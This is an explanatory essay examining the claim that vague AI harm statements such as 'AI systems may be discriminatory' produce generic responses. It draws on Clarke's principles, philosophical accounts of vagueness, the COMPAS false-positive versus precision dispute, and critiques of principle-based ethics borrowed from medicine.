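# Vague descriptions of harm in AI ethics and the generic responses they produce

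## The claim and where it comes from

AI ethics is the part of applied ethics concerned with how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the writing in the field starts from harm statements, which are claims that an AI system does, or could, set back someone's interests. A typical example is "AI systems may be discriminatory." In 2021 Jessica Morley, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, and five co-authors argued that such statements are too vague, and that the vagueness leads people to give broad, generic responses when they ought to address a particular harm in depth.

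The claim takes up two sentences of a long paper that is mainly about something else, but the reasoning is still in use. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) sorts AI harms into more than 66 types and recommends fine distinctions, arguing that they let organisations replace "coarse, ad hoc controls" with safeguards that fit each harm.

### Guidelines, principles, harms and risks

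Morley and her co-authors were writing about AI ethics guidelines, documents in which companies, governments and other bodies set out how AI should be developed and used. Most are not law. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 such documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18; universities, professional bodies, charities and international organisations accounted for most of the rest. The number kept growing, and Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) reviewed 200 in *Worldwide AI ethics*. *Ethics Testing* (2026), a proposal for finding harms in generative AI systems, still takes its definition of ethics from the 17 principles in that review.

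A principle is a high-level norm, such as fairness, privacy or non-maleficence (avoiding harm). *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) distinguishes principles from rules on the grounds that a rule overrides further reasoning, while a principle leaves room for it. Jobin and her co-authors sorted the contents of their 84 documents into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, and non-maleficence in 60, but no principle appeared in all of them. These counts overstate the agreement, because the documents diverged on what each principle means, why it matters, whom it concerns and how to carry it out. The researchers grouped non-discrimination, equality, diversity, accessibility and redress under "justice and fairness", so a firm could work on any one of these without addressing the others.

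*The terminology of AI regulation* (Coleman, Baldridge and Sandhu) treats harm as damage that an AI system causes and risk as damage that has not occurred but might. The paper mentions a recruiting tool at Amazon that favoured men over women. A woman whom such a tool passes over suffers a harm, while the chance, before the tool is used, that it will pass her over is a risk. The principle of fairness applies to both, and a company can sincerely endorse it without knowing that either exists. Strictly, "AI systems may be discriminatory" describes a risk, because it contains the word "may", but writers on AI ethics seldom distinguish the two words, and the term "harm statement" covers both.

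### Clarke on vague concerns

An earlier source of the complaint about vagueness is *Why the World Wants Controls over Artificial Intelligence*, the first in a series of articles on responsible AI that Roger Clarke, an Australian information-technology consultant and visiting professor, published in 2019. Clarke (2019) set out to explain public unease about the technology and wrote that many of the concerns "may be keenly-felt, but are vague". His examples include the disruption of a system in which people get their income from work, the undermining of human rights, the dominance of the powerful over the weak, and a loss of meaning in human life. Clarke did not dismiss these worries, but he objected that an organisation wishing to behave well could not tell from them what to do.

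Clarke therefore proposed a sharper wording to guide responsible behaviour. On this account, AI produces errors of inference, decision and action, which come from artefacts (things people have made) that operate more or less independently. Nobody can explain the errors rationally, and it may be impossible to investigate them, correct them or make amends. This wording is much more exact than "the undermining of human rights" because it identifies a kind of event and several things that make it worse. But Clarke immediately added that "even this expression requires unpacking" before anyone could design safeguards, and he broke it down into five underlying factors.

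Clarke (2019) supplied the safeguards in the second article in the series, *Principles and Business Processes for Responsible AI*. It contains 50 principles, compiled from 30 earlier documents and worded as instructions, and a key linking each of the five factors to the instructions that address it. The table lists each factor with one or two of its linked instructions, paraphrased.

| Underlying factor | What can go wrong | Linked instruction |
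|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of artefacts | Software acts before a person can step in | Keep autonomous behaviour under human control |
| Assumptions about data | Errors and mismatched definitions carry over into decisions | Ensure that the data are good enough and relevant |
| Assumptions about inference | Analysts apply a technique to data it does not suit | Use validated techniques and test the results |
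| Opaque inference | Nobody can explain a decision, so nobody can contest it | Give affected people an explanation they can understand |
| Irresponsibility | Nobody divides the duties among researchers, developers, sellers and users | Make the responsible organisation easy to find and provide remedies |

The method matters more here than the list. Clarke began with a feeling, restated it as a type of event, and then looked for the conditions that let the event happen, because a safeguard has to act on one of those conditions. He recommended that organisations assess risk in the same order. Analysts first identify the people affected, what those people value and the categories of harm they could suffer. They then look for threats and vulnerabilities, check which safeguards already exist, and only then choose new ones. He wanted them to repeat the analysis from the standpoint of each affected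 group, because a company assessing its own risks counts harm to outsiders only where that harm might also hurt the company.

Clarke acknowledged that even the instructions in the right-hand column are fairly general. In *Principles for Responsible AI*, a shorter version for engineers, Clarke (2019) called a set of principles "no more than a checklist". One of the fifty principles requires safeguards against negative impacts, and he noted that engineers would have to work out how to apply it in each setting.

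Discrimination is not among Clarke's examples of a vague concern. One of the fifty instructions does call for fair and equal treatment and for avoiding unfair discrimination and bias, even where the law allows them, but his key does not tie that instruction to any of the five factors. The sharper formulation also fits discrimination only in part. A hiring system can disadvantage women while working just as its makers intended, with a full explanation available to anyone who asks. Clarke's formulation would miss that case because it addresses a worry about unexplained error.

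### The sentence in its paragraph

Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) took up the point two years later in *Ethics as a Service*. Four of the six authors had already published a survey of tools meant to help developers turn principles into practice, and had been disappointed by most of them. *Ethics as a Service* argues that these shortcomings do not make the effort to build ethics into AI design futile. It proposes dividing the work between companies and an independent ethics board, which is the "service" of the title.

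The sentence about discrimination comes early, in a section on making ethical guidance less abstract. The authors have just observed that more than 160 guideline documents exist and that their concepts vary widely. They consider this variety, and the confusion it causes, unsurprising for two reasons. The first, for which they cite Clarke, is that people poorly understand many of the harms the principles are supposed to prevent because the descriptions are too vague. They say vague statements such as "AI systems may be discriminatory" produce "broad and generic rather than deep and specific responses". The second reason, from the legal scholar Margarita Robles Carrillo, is that ethical ideas differ between cultures and change over time.

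The authors then warn that, without clear guidance, organisations may practise "ethics washing", making themselves look more ethical than they are, or "ethics shopping", picking whichever principles suit what they already do. Critics have therefore called principles too flexible to help practitioners. The authors reject part of that criticism because they see principles as foundations, as a constitution is to ordinary legislation. So their remark about vague harm statements is a concession they make before defending principles.

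The authors use the claim to explain why guidelines vary so much, yet generic responses ought to look alike. Both could be true if each organisation interprets a loosely described harm in its own way, so that the documents differ in interpretation but remain equally general. That would fit Jobin and colleagues' finding that guidelines use the same words but interpret them differently. But the authors never say what counts as a "response". It could be a guideline, a technical tool, a company policy or a law, and the claim might hold for some of these and fail for others.

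The citation gives the claim less support than it seems to. The reference list cites Clarke's second article, on principles and business processes, whereas the passage about keenly felt but vague concerns is in his first. In the second, Clarke wrote that business ethics inherits the vagueness of ethics in general, and he left "justice" and "human dignity" out of his fifty principles as abstractions that needed breaking down. But he did not argue in either article that vague wording causes poor understanding of harms or makes responses generic. He expected vague ethics to lead to inaction, because it supplies excuses for doing nothing. He also scored 30 guideline documents against his fifty principles and found that they covered ten on average. This measures how many principles a document covers, and a document could mention all fifty while describing every harm vaguely.

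Some of the same authors had earlier written a much fuller description of harm. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) includes a table of ethical concerns about algorithms, with an entry for "unfair outcomes". The entry explains that an action may be discriminatory if it disproportionately affects one group, and gives the example of predictive policing tools that lead to police arresting, jailing or physically harming more people of colour. This example identifies the type of system, who uses it, who is harmed and how. The 2021 paper gives no source for its vague example, which may be a composite of many such sentences.

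### Generic and specific responses

The paper does not define the contrast at the end of the claim. A generic response is a measure that people would propose whatever the harm was. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Best Practices* (2019) recommends an AI review board that addresses ethical questions, evaluates early projects and checks deployments against fundamental principles. This advice would be the same for a hiring tool, a delivery drone or a chatbot that leaks medical records.

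A specific response targets one way a harm comes about, and people can check whether it worked against that harm. Suppose a hiring tool gives applicants lower scores when their applications contain signs that they are women. The company could test the tool on pairs of applications that differ only in those signs, and keep it out of use until both applications in each pair get the same score. If the women's applications still score lower, anyone with the results can see that the measure has not yet worked.

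The criticism of generic responses is only that, on their own, they give no reason to expect a particular harm to become rarer and no way to find out whether it has. They can still be useful. A review board might order the paired test, and an organisation that faces harms nobody has foreseen may need a board precisely because the board's remit is open.

### Three steps to test

With these terms in place, the claim breaks into three steps:

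1. Guidelines and similar documents describe the harms of AI vaguely.
2. Because the descriptions are vague, people understand the harms poorly.
3. As a result, the responses people choose are generic.

Morley and colleagues link vagueness to poor understanding in one sentence and to generic responses in the next, without stating that poor understanding causes the generic responses. That is the natural reading, but vagueness could also lead to generic responses directly. For example, an engineer who understands a harm well may still receive a vague instruction from management and satisfy it with a training course.

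The paper asserts all three steps and offers no data for any of them. It does not count vague statements in a sample of guidelines, test what readers took from them, or compare the measures that followed vague and exact descriptions of the same harm. An earlier survey by the same researchers does not provide this evidence either, since it examined tools for developers. This is not a serious fault in a paper that proposes a system of governance, but others who cite the sentence are citing a plausible opinion from experienced researchers.

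Each step could fail separately. The first can be checked by counting, and the answer may differ between a two-page corporate statement and a technical report. The second may reverse cause and effect, since people who do not yet understand a harm can hardly describe it exactly. In that case better wording would have to wait for better research. As an alternative to the third, Morley and her co-authors suggest in their introduction that the gap between ethical theory and practice may partly reflect a wish among influential companies to keep AI ethics self-regulated and delay legislation. A company with that motive would choose a generic response because it is cheap and commits the company to little, and would keep doing so even after someone had described the harm to it exactly.

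## What "AI systems may be discriminatory" leaves open

Counting the vague harm statements in a set of guidelines requires a test for vagueness, and Morley and her co-authors gave an example but no test. A workable test is whether the statement is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open facts on which the right response depends. Almost every word of "AI systems may be discriminatory" leaves such facts open.

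### The sentence word by word

"AI systems" covers software that ranks job applicants, sets credit limits, reads X-rays or writes poems, so a reader cannot tell which system the writer means, what it does or where people use it. The setting matters because the same output can hurt a person in one place and help them in another. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) examines tools that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. A mistaken high score can bring a stricter penalty where judges use the tool in sentencing, but some agencies use such scores to decide who gets help staying out of trouble, and there the same mistake may benefit the person.

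"AI systems may be discriminatory" doesn't specify how often they discriminate or under what conditions. The sentence is true if a single system could treat one group worse on one occasion, and also if most systems do so every day. Those two situations call for very different amounts of effort. The proposal for the European Union's AI Act, quoted in *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), judged whether a system was high-risk by "both the severity of the possible harm and its probability of occurrence", and "may" specifies neither. Writers still have a good reason to use the word, because the more specific a claim is, the less likely it is to be true, as the entry *Vagueness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. People who draft guidelines for every industry at once would often be wrong if they gave a number, but they can hardly be wrong if they write "may".

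"Discriminatory" leaves the most open, because it doesn't specify which group is harmed, compared with whom, what they lose or what causes the loss. Naming the group matters even when the total amount of harm is known. Beckers and colleagues imagine two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Under one policy the 1,000 are chosen at random, and under the other they are all poor African Americans. A measure of total harm would rate the policies as equally bad, and only a count by group would show the difference.

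A claim of harm also requires a comparison, though this is less obvious. Under the definition that Beckers and colleagues propose, an event harms someone if it leaves that person below some default level of well-being and an alternative would have led to a better outcome. The choice of default and alternatives changes the answer. Beckers and colleagues discuss a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while a drastic treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive. Richens, Beard and Thompson, whose earlier definition compares each treatment with no treatment, conclude that the mild one harms nobody and the drastic one harms 10% of patients. Beckers and colleagues use the same medical facts but compare all three options with one another, and they conclude that the mild treatment harms 16% of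 patients and the drastic one harms 20%.

The word "discriminatory" also leaves open which comparison is meant. If hiring software gives a woman a low rank, she may have done worse than a man with an equivalent CV, worse than the average male applicant, or worse than she would have done with a human recruiter. These comparisons can give different results, since software might treat women better than the recruiter it replaced and still rank them below equally qualified men.

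The type of harm also varies. *Eliciting Discrimination Risks in Algorithmic Systems* (Manerba, 2024) reviewed several lists of AI harms and found overlapping categories under different names. One widely used list separates allocative harms, in which a group is denied resources or opportunities, from representational harms, in which a system demeans, stereotypes or leaves out a group, and quality-of-service harms, in which a system works less well for some people than for others. An image generator that draws every nurse as a woman and a bank that refuses loans to women could both be called "discriminatory", though only the bank withholds money.

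The sentence gives no harm pathway, which is the chain of steps by which a property of a system causes someone a loss. It also mentions no people. Its grammatical subject is "AI systems", so a developer, a buyer and a regulator can each conclude that somebody else should act. A complete harm statement would specify the system with its task and setting, the group, the comparison, the loss, the pathway, the likelihood and severity, and the people who can act.

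### Three readings in one hiring process

Even within hiring, the sentence can describe different problems. The three cases in the table are hypothetical, and a single employer could have all three problems at once.

| Part of the statement | CV ranking | Video interview | Job advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Software that ranks CVs, which a vendor trained on the employer's past hires | Speech recognition that turns spoken answers into text for automatic scoring | A platform's software for choosing who sees an advertisement |
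| Group | Women | Applicants with certain accents | People over 50 |
| Comparison | Men with equivalent CVs | Applicants who give equally good answers in other accents | Younger people with the same qualifications |
| Loss | A place on the shortlist | Marks for a good answer, and perhaps the job | The chance to apply |
| Pathway | The employer used to favour men, so the model learns to mark down signs that an applicant is a woman | The training recordings contain few such accents, so the software garbles the answers and the scoring program marks the garbled text | Younger people clicked on similar advertisements more often, so the software shows this one mainly to them |
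| Who could act | The vendor, or the employer that supplied the records | The supplier of the speech recognition, or the employer that relies on the scores | The platform, or the employer that buys the advertisement |

An engineer who knows only that a hiring system is "discriminatory" cannot tell whether a more accurate model would help or hurt. The CV ranker already predicts well whom the employer would have hired, and fitting the old decisions more closely would make things worse for women. The interview software transcribes some accents badly, and this particular harm would disappear if it transcribed every accent perfectly.

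The evidence is also in different places. An employer could find the first two problems in its own records, by comparing the ranks of similar CVs or checking transcripts against recordings. The people who never saw the advertisement don't appear in those records. An auditor might establish that the employer treated every applicant over 50 fairly and still miss the harm, because it happened before anyone applied.

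A reader cannot work out the pathway from the other rows either. Fewer older people would also see the advertisement if the employer had told the platform to show it only to people under 40. The system, the group and the loss would be the same, but the employer would have made the choice directly, and changing the platform's predictions would not fix the problem. The employer could completely solve any one of the three problems in the table, and "AI systems may be discriminatory" would still be just as true of its hiring.

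The table doesn't include likelihood or severity, which would have to come from tests on a real system. "Certain accents" is also still vague, and an engineer would want to know which accents and how many more errors the software makes on each.

### Four faults that share a name

People use "vague" for several faults that need different fixes. The philosopher Scott Soames opens *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation* (2010) with a conversation in which he told a benefits officer that both his children were over 21. The officer replied that this was too vague, because employees' children could in some circumstances stay on the insurance policy until they turned 26. Yet "over 21" is about as precise as ordinary language gets. Soames concludes that vagueness in the everyday sense depends on context, since a remark is vague if it is not specific enough to answer the question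 at hand. Philosophers of language instead call a term vague if it has borderline cases.

Morley and her co-authors complained about vagueness in the everyday sense, so the same harm statement can be too vague for one reader and specific enough for another. A legislator deciding whether to make employers test their hiring software may need to know little more than that such software sometimes discriminates, but the engineer who has to write the test needs the details in nearly every row of the table.

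Much of the trouble with the sentence is its generality. "AI systems" covers many different cases, just as "child" covers both boys and girls. More facts can fix this, since someone investigating a particular employer can replace "AI systems" with "the CV ranker" and "may" with a measured rate. But generality is also useful. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it saves labour and lets people apply a lesson from one case to similar ones.

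Ambiguity is different, because an ambiguous word has more than one meaning. "Child" can mean anyone's offspring, including a man of 60, or only a young person. "Discriminatory" can mean that someone treats people differently because of their group, or that a practice has worse results for a group, whatever the reason, and the law has further definitions. Studying the CV ranker won't show which meaning a writer intended, but the writer can settle the question by stating it.

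Philosophers who discuss vagueness usually have borderline cases in mind. A woman of 48 is neither clearly an "older worker" nor clearly not one. Better information can settle some doubts of this kind. In the encyclopedia's example, a mother cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese, so she calculates his body mass index. Other doubts remain when all the facts are known, because the word has no sharp boundary, and people can only draw a line. The "over 50" in the table is such a line. So is the four-fifths rule from American employment practice, which *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes as a common convention in fairness research. Under this rule, it is a sign of adverse impact if an employer selects members of a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The rule therefore separates an employer that shortlists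 women at 79% of the men's rate from one that does so at 81%, although there is no known moral difference between the two. Soames notes that courts often have to draw such lines when the wording of a statute does not settle a case, and that they look to the legislators' purposes for guidance.

The last fault, if it is one, is essential contestedness. A concept is essentially contested when people reasonably and persistently disagree about its proper meaning. The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the idea in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), with examples such as art and democracy, and critics of AI principles later borrowed it. Gallie held that the proper use of these concepts "inevitably involves endless disputes". People use such a concept to praise an achievement with several parts, which they can rank differently by importance, and new circumstances can change what counts as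 achieving it. Each side also knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs.

Gallie illustrated this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. The championship has no points or referees, and the title goes to whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction and another for swerve, and each team's supporters regard it as the true champion. The supporters can agree about how every ball was bowled and still disagree about which team won.

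*Measurement and Fairness* (2019), a paper on how computer systems turn social concepts into numbers, treats fairness as a contested concept. When a speaker calls a system "discriminatory" to accuse it of unfairness, the meaning of the accusation depends on what the speaker thinks fairness is. One employer may think that fair hiring means giving equal scores to equal CVs. Another may think that it also means allowing for the reasons why some people's CVs are thinner. Research can show both of them what their software does, but not which of them is right about fairness. If the first employer says "by fair I mean equal scores", the meaning is clear, but the second will still reply that equal scores are not what matters. *Measurement and Fairness* therefore asks only that people who measure a contested concept state which understanding of it they are measuring.

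The four faults overlap. Gallie remarked that contested concepts tend to be ambiguous at first and persistently vague later, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity. Sorting the faults by how to resolve them is still useful. More facts resolve generality and some borderline cases. Someone with the standing to decide has to settle the remaining borderline cases. To resolve ambiguity, the writer has to state what they mean. Contested concepts require an argument about values, which may never end.

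### COMPAS and two meanings of "biased"

Even when a writer names the system, the place, the group and the year, the word "biased" can have two meanings that lead to opposite conclusions, as a 2016 dispute about American courts showed. The dispute began with an article by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. *Machine Bias* examined COMPAS, a commercial program made by Northpointe that scores a defendant's risk of committing another crime. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

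The newsroom described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them with court and jail records. To compare errors, they used the 7,214 defendants they could follow for two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. The reporters treated every score above 4, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, except for traffic tickets and some other minor matters.

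| Measure | What it gives | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Of those with no new arrest, the share with a medium or high score | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | Of those with a new arrest, the share with a low score | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Precision | Of those with a medium or high score, the share with a new arrest | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

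ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the program was biased against Black defendants, because those with no new arrest were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that, as the third row shows, a medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race, so a judge who relied on the score would not be misled about either group. The company called the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different distributions of scores. ProPublica's response quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's.

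The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on the same mistakes. The false positive rate divides the 805 Black defendants who had a medium or high score and no new arrest by all Black defendants with no new arrest. Precision is the share of the 2,174 Black defendants with a medium or high score who were arrested again, so the same 805 people lower it. ProPublica made this mistake in its answer to Northpointe, which stated that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants were misclassified", compared with 23% of similarly scored white defendants. Among defendants with a medium or high score, the share with no new arrest was actually 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants. Read literally, ProPublica's sentence describes a measure on which the program did slightly worse by white defendants.

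*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a flaw in the data as well. A mistake in assembling the two-year dataset raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affects precision, so the figures in the last row of the table are probably too high. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, and the gap that ProPublica reported remains.

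Every row has a deeper problem, which is that COMPAS predicts arrests. *Measurement and Fairness* points out that arrests are a poor stand-in for crimes, because police arrest some innocent people and never catch many guilty ones. If officers arrest Black residents more readily than white residents for the same conduct, some Black defendants the table counts as correct predictions behaved no worse than white defendants it counts as mistakes. A "false positive" here means only that the person had no recorded new arrest.

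### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

Researchers have turned both positions into fairness metrics, formulas that compare a system's results across groups. One, equal false positive rates, requires that among people who do not reoffend, the same share of each group receives the high-risk label. The other, equal precision, requires that among people with the high-risk label, the same share of each group goes on to reoffend. Chouldechova calls precision "positive predictive value" (PPV) and equal precision "predictive parity."

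It would be natural to ask Northpointe for a better program that met both conditions. Chouldechova showed why this would be so hard to deliver. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. Let FPR be the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the program labels low-risk. Then for any group and any program that sorts people into high and low risk:

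FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people will reoffend and 500 will not. A program with an FNR of 0.4 labels 60% of those who will reoffend, or 300 people, as high-risk. If its PPV is 0.6, those 300 are 60% of everyone labeled high-risk, so the program also gives the label to 200 people who will not reoffend. Its false positive rate is therefore 200 out of 500, or 40%.

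In a second group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.3, a program with the same PPV and FNR labels 180 of the 300 future reoffenders as high-risk, along with 120 of the 700 people who will not reoffend. The false positive rate is about 17%. The program is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders, yet someone in the first group who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly labeled high-risk. The difference in base rates is enough to cause this, even if nobody puts prejudice into the program.

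The counts from Broward County fit the formula. About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had a new arrest. With these rates and the precision and false negative rates in ProPublica's table, the formula gives false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The results that ProPublica and Northpointe reported both follow from the same numbers.

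The formula rules out only equality in all three quantities at once, so a designer could equalise precision and false positive rates by letting the false negative rates differ. In the worked example, lowering the false positive rate from 40% to 17% without losing precision would mean missing about 74% of the reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate, compared with 40% in the other. Few courts would accept that, and victims of crime in the first group could fairly call it discrimination against them. All three quantities can be equal only if the program makes no mistakes or the groups have equal base rates.

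*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the result to three broad notions of fairness for a risk score. The first requires both groups to have the same distribution of scores. The second requires this separately among people who reoffend and among people who don't. The third requires a given score to mean the same chance of reoffending in both groups. When the two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score that predicts anything can satisfy any two of these. The first and third conflict because, if both groups had the same distribution of scores and a given score meant the same risk in each, they would reoffend at the same rate.

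The same paper proves that no finite checklist of fairness metrics can certify a system as fair. A metric typically compares an average across two groups, and any finite set of averages can match while the groups still differ in some other respect that another metric would show. But the theorem does not guarantee that this difference harms anyone.

Some researchers have tried to avoid the conflict by changing the base rates. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), base rates can change because people decide whether to obey the rules partly in response to how the system will classify them. Equal error rates and equal precision can then be achieved together. But if obeying the rules is systematically harder for one group, the paper finds that this works only when the stakes of classification differ between the groups. Many people would consider different rewards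 for the same behaviour a new unfairness. Adjusting the data is a weaker remedy. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to give the groups equal base rates. The usual metrics then suggested parity, but a measurement using data from audit studies still showed a gap of about 10%.

Anyone making a precise claim of harm about a system like COMPAS therefore has to name the measure behind it. "COMPAS is biased against Black defendants" is true if bias means unequal false positive rates and false, or nearly so, if it means unequal precision. If a writer leaves the measure out, the company can answer a different charge, as Northpointe did. Naming the measure removes this ambiguity, but it does not settle which measure should count as bias. Gallie argued that people in such a dispute share a concept,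 rather than talking about two different things, if they all take the same example as their model. Both sides here could appeal to a court that treats defendants alike whatever their race, but they disagree about which feature of such a court matters most.

Choosing a fairness measure is easier when the statement also specifies the loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers some rules of thumb. Where a positive result only leads to a second look, as in medical screening, the worst error may be missing someone, so equal false negative rates may matter most. Where it leads to detention, a false positive jails someone who would not have offended, so equal false positive rates are the natural requirement. A doctor who applies one threshold on a clinical score to all patients needs the score to mean the same thing for each of them.

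Chouldechova shows exactly how a gap in false positive rates can lead to a gap in sentences. Suppose that a high-risk label adds a fixed amount of time to a sentence. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference between the groups is that extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, a label that added ten months would give Black defendants who would not have reoffended sentences about two months longer, on average, than those of their white counterparts. Making the label equally precise for both groups would not reduce this difference.

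Researchers who study examinations have faced this problem before. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) recounts how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed competing formulas for fair educational and employment tests, found that the formulas disagreed, and largely stopped looking after 1976. One of them, Nancy Cole, wrote in 2001 that about thirty years of research had produced no analysis that clearly showed whether a test was fair. Others argued that the formulas express different values and that no one can choose among them on statistical grounds alone.

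The same choice arises for the CV ranker in the hiring example. "Marks women down" might mean that a smaller share of women than of men reach the shortlist, that the ranker rejects a larger share of suitable women than of suitable men, or that the shortlisted women are better than the shortlisted men, which would suggest that the women were held to a higher standard. An employer can count who reaches the shortlist and interview them to learn how good they are. It seldom finds out how many of the rejected women were suitable, because it never meets them, so the second measure, which most directly reflects the harm to suitable women, is the hardest to obtain.

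## Why critics say principles do not guide action

Many AI ethics guidelines include the principle that AI systems should not discriminate, which mirrors the harm statement "AI systems may be discriminatory". Critics object that such principles are not action-guiding, meaning that a person cannot tell from them which available actions are required, allowed or forbidden. This critique is older and much better developed than the two sentences in *Ethics as a Service*, and it includes reasons that those sentences lack. But the critics were writing about principles, so extending their critique to descriptions of harm requires a further argument.

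### How agreement produces vagueness

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out the version of this criticism that later critics have built on. He began with how people write guidelines. They want principles that companies, governments and the public can all accept, for systems as different as medical scanners and credit scores. The more parties and settings a text has to suit, the fewer definite commitments everyone can share, so writers turn to abstractions such as "fair" and "human dignity".

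*The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) gives the contrasting example of technology companies that have promised not to develop technology for autonomous weapons. An engineer can tell from that promise which projects to refuse, and outsiders can tell whether the company has kept it. But the promise matters to only one sector, and many people reject it. Accepting the principle that AI should benefit humanity commits people to so little that hardly anyone rejects it.

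Mittelstadt next argues that people interpret the words in shared principles differently. Fairness, for example, is an essentially contested concept in Gallie's sense, so two employers with incompatible ideas of fair hiring can sign the same guideline. Their disagreement appears only when somebody has to build or buy a hiring system. Mittelstadt grants that loose wording can be useful because it lets people adapt a principle to its setting, but he warns against mistaking a compromise over words for agreement about what to do.

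Developers have to decide what the contested words require, and they have no common plan for doing so. *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) quotes a warning from Morley and her co-authors that practitioners may choose whichever tool fits the most convenient reading of a principle, even if society would prefer a different reading.

Mittelstadt adds that wide agreement on a principle does not give authority to the rules people derive from it. Suppose a hundred organisations endorse fairness and one of them decides that fairness in hiring means equal false negative rates. The other ninety-nine have not endorsed that rule, so the organisation has to defend it separately. Two companies can therefore sincerely follow the same guideline and end up with conflicting requirements. Mittelstadt suggested to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in evidence reproduced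 on openparliament.ca, that guidelines might be able to define a fair decision for a single sector at most, because what counts as discriminatory varies between sectors.

The argument is conceptual, and its first step depends on how a group reaches agreement. A text that every party must sign tends towards abstraction, but a legislature can outvote a minority and so adopt a definite rule that many people dislike.

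### The earlier dispute in medical ethics

Medical ethicists had this argument decades earlier. Principlism, the approach that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard in the field, is based on four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Many AI guidelines list similar principles. In *A Critique of Principlism* (1990), the philosophers Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert objected that these principles give much less guidance than they appear to. The principle of justice, for instance, doesn't explain what is just, so a doctor who consults it still has to work that out alone. Clouser and Gert thought that the principles were at best "checklists naming issues worth remembering", and that at worst they confused people because they looked like a theory but were a collection of unrelated ideas.

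A checklist still has some value, and Whittlestone and colleagues think AI principles can serve as one. An engineer who sees "fairness" on a list may ask a question about the CV ranker that would otherwise not have come up, but the list will not help them judge the answer.

In another paper from 1990, *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems*, Henry Richardson proposed a method for turning principles into instructions, which he called specification. It means narrowing a general norm by adding who, what, where, when and how, while checking that the result fits with the other norms one accepts. "Avoid discrimination" might become "the CV ranker must not place a woman below a man with an equivalent CV". A further round might produce an instruction that an engineer can follow and an auditor can check, such as requiring the vendor to run the paired test, with CVs that differ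 only in signs of the applicant's sex, before each release.

Each round involves a choice that the principle leaves open. One was to compare women with equally qualified men rather than with the average male applicant. Another is how to treat a two-year career break. The test should vary the break within each pair if it counts as a sign of the applicant's sex, but hold it constant if it counts as a fact about her experience. Those two tests could give opposite results for the same ranker, and both are specifications of "avoid discrimination". Richardson's method answers part of Clouser and Gert's complaint by showing that principles can lead to instructions, but it doesn't settle who is entitled to choose among the possible instructions.

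Whittlestone and colleagues report that Beauchamp and Childress accept that their four principles are guidelines that people must make specific before using them in a clinic, and that they also want an account of how to balance principles that conflict.

### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Mittelstadt argues that even if the principles of medical ethics are just as abstract as those of AI ethics, doctors manage with them because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

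**Common aims and fiduciary duties.** A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put another person's interests first. Doctors owe this duty to their patients, and both broadly want the same thing. Employees of a private AI company owe their main duty to its shareholders. A woman whom the CV ranker places too low is not the vendor's client or customer, and what is good for her may cost the vendor money. Mittelstadt concludes that putting principles into practice in AI becomes a contest between interests, whereas in medicine it is more cooperative.

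Medicine worked out over centuries what a good doctor does, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses in American research. The American Medical Association's code dates from 1847 and now covers many practices in detail. The codes of the two main computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, are short and theoretical by comparison. AI developers also come from many disciplines and may never see the effects of their design choices.

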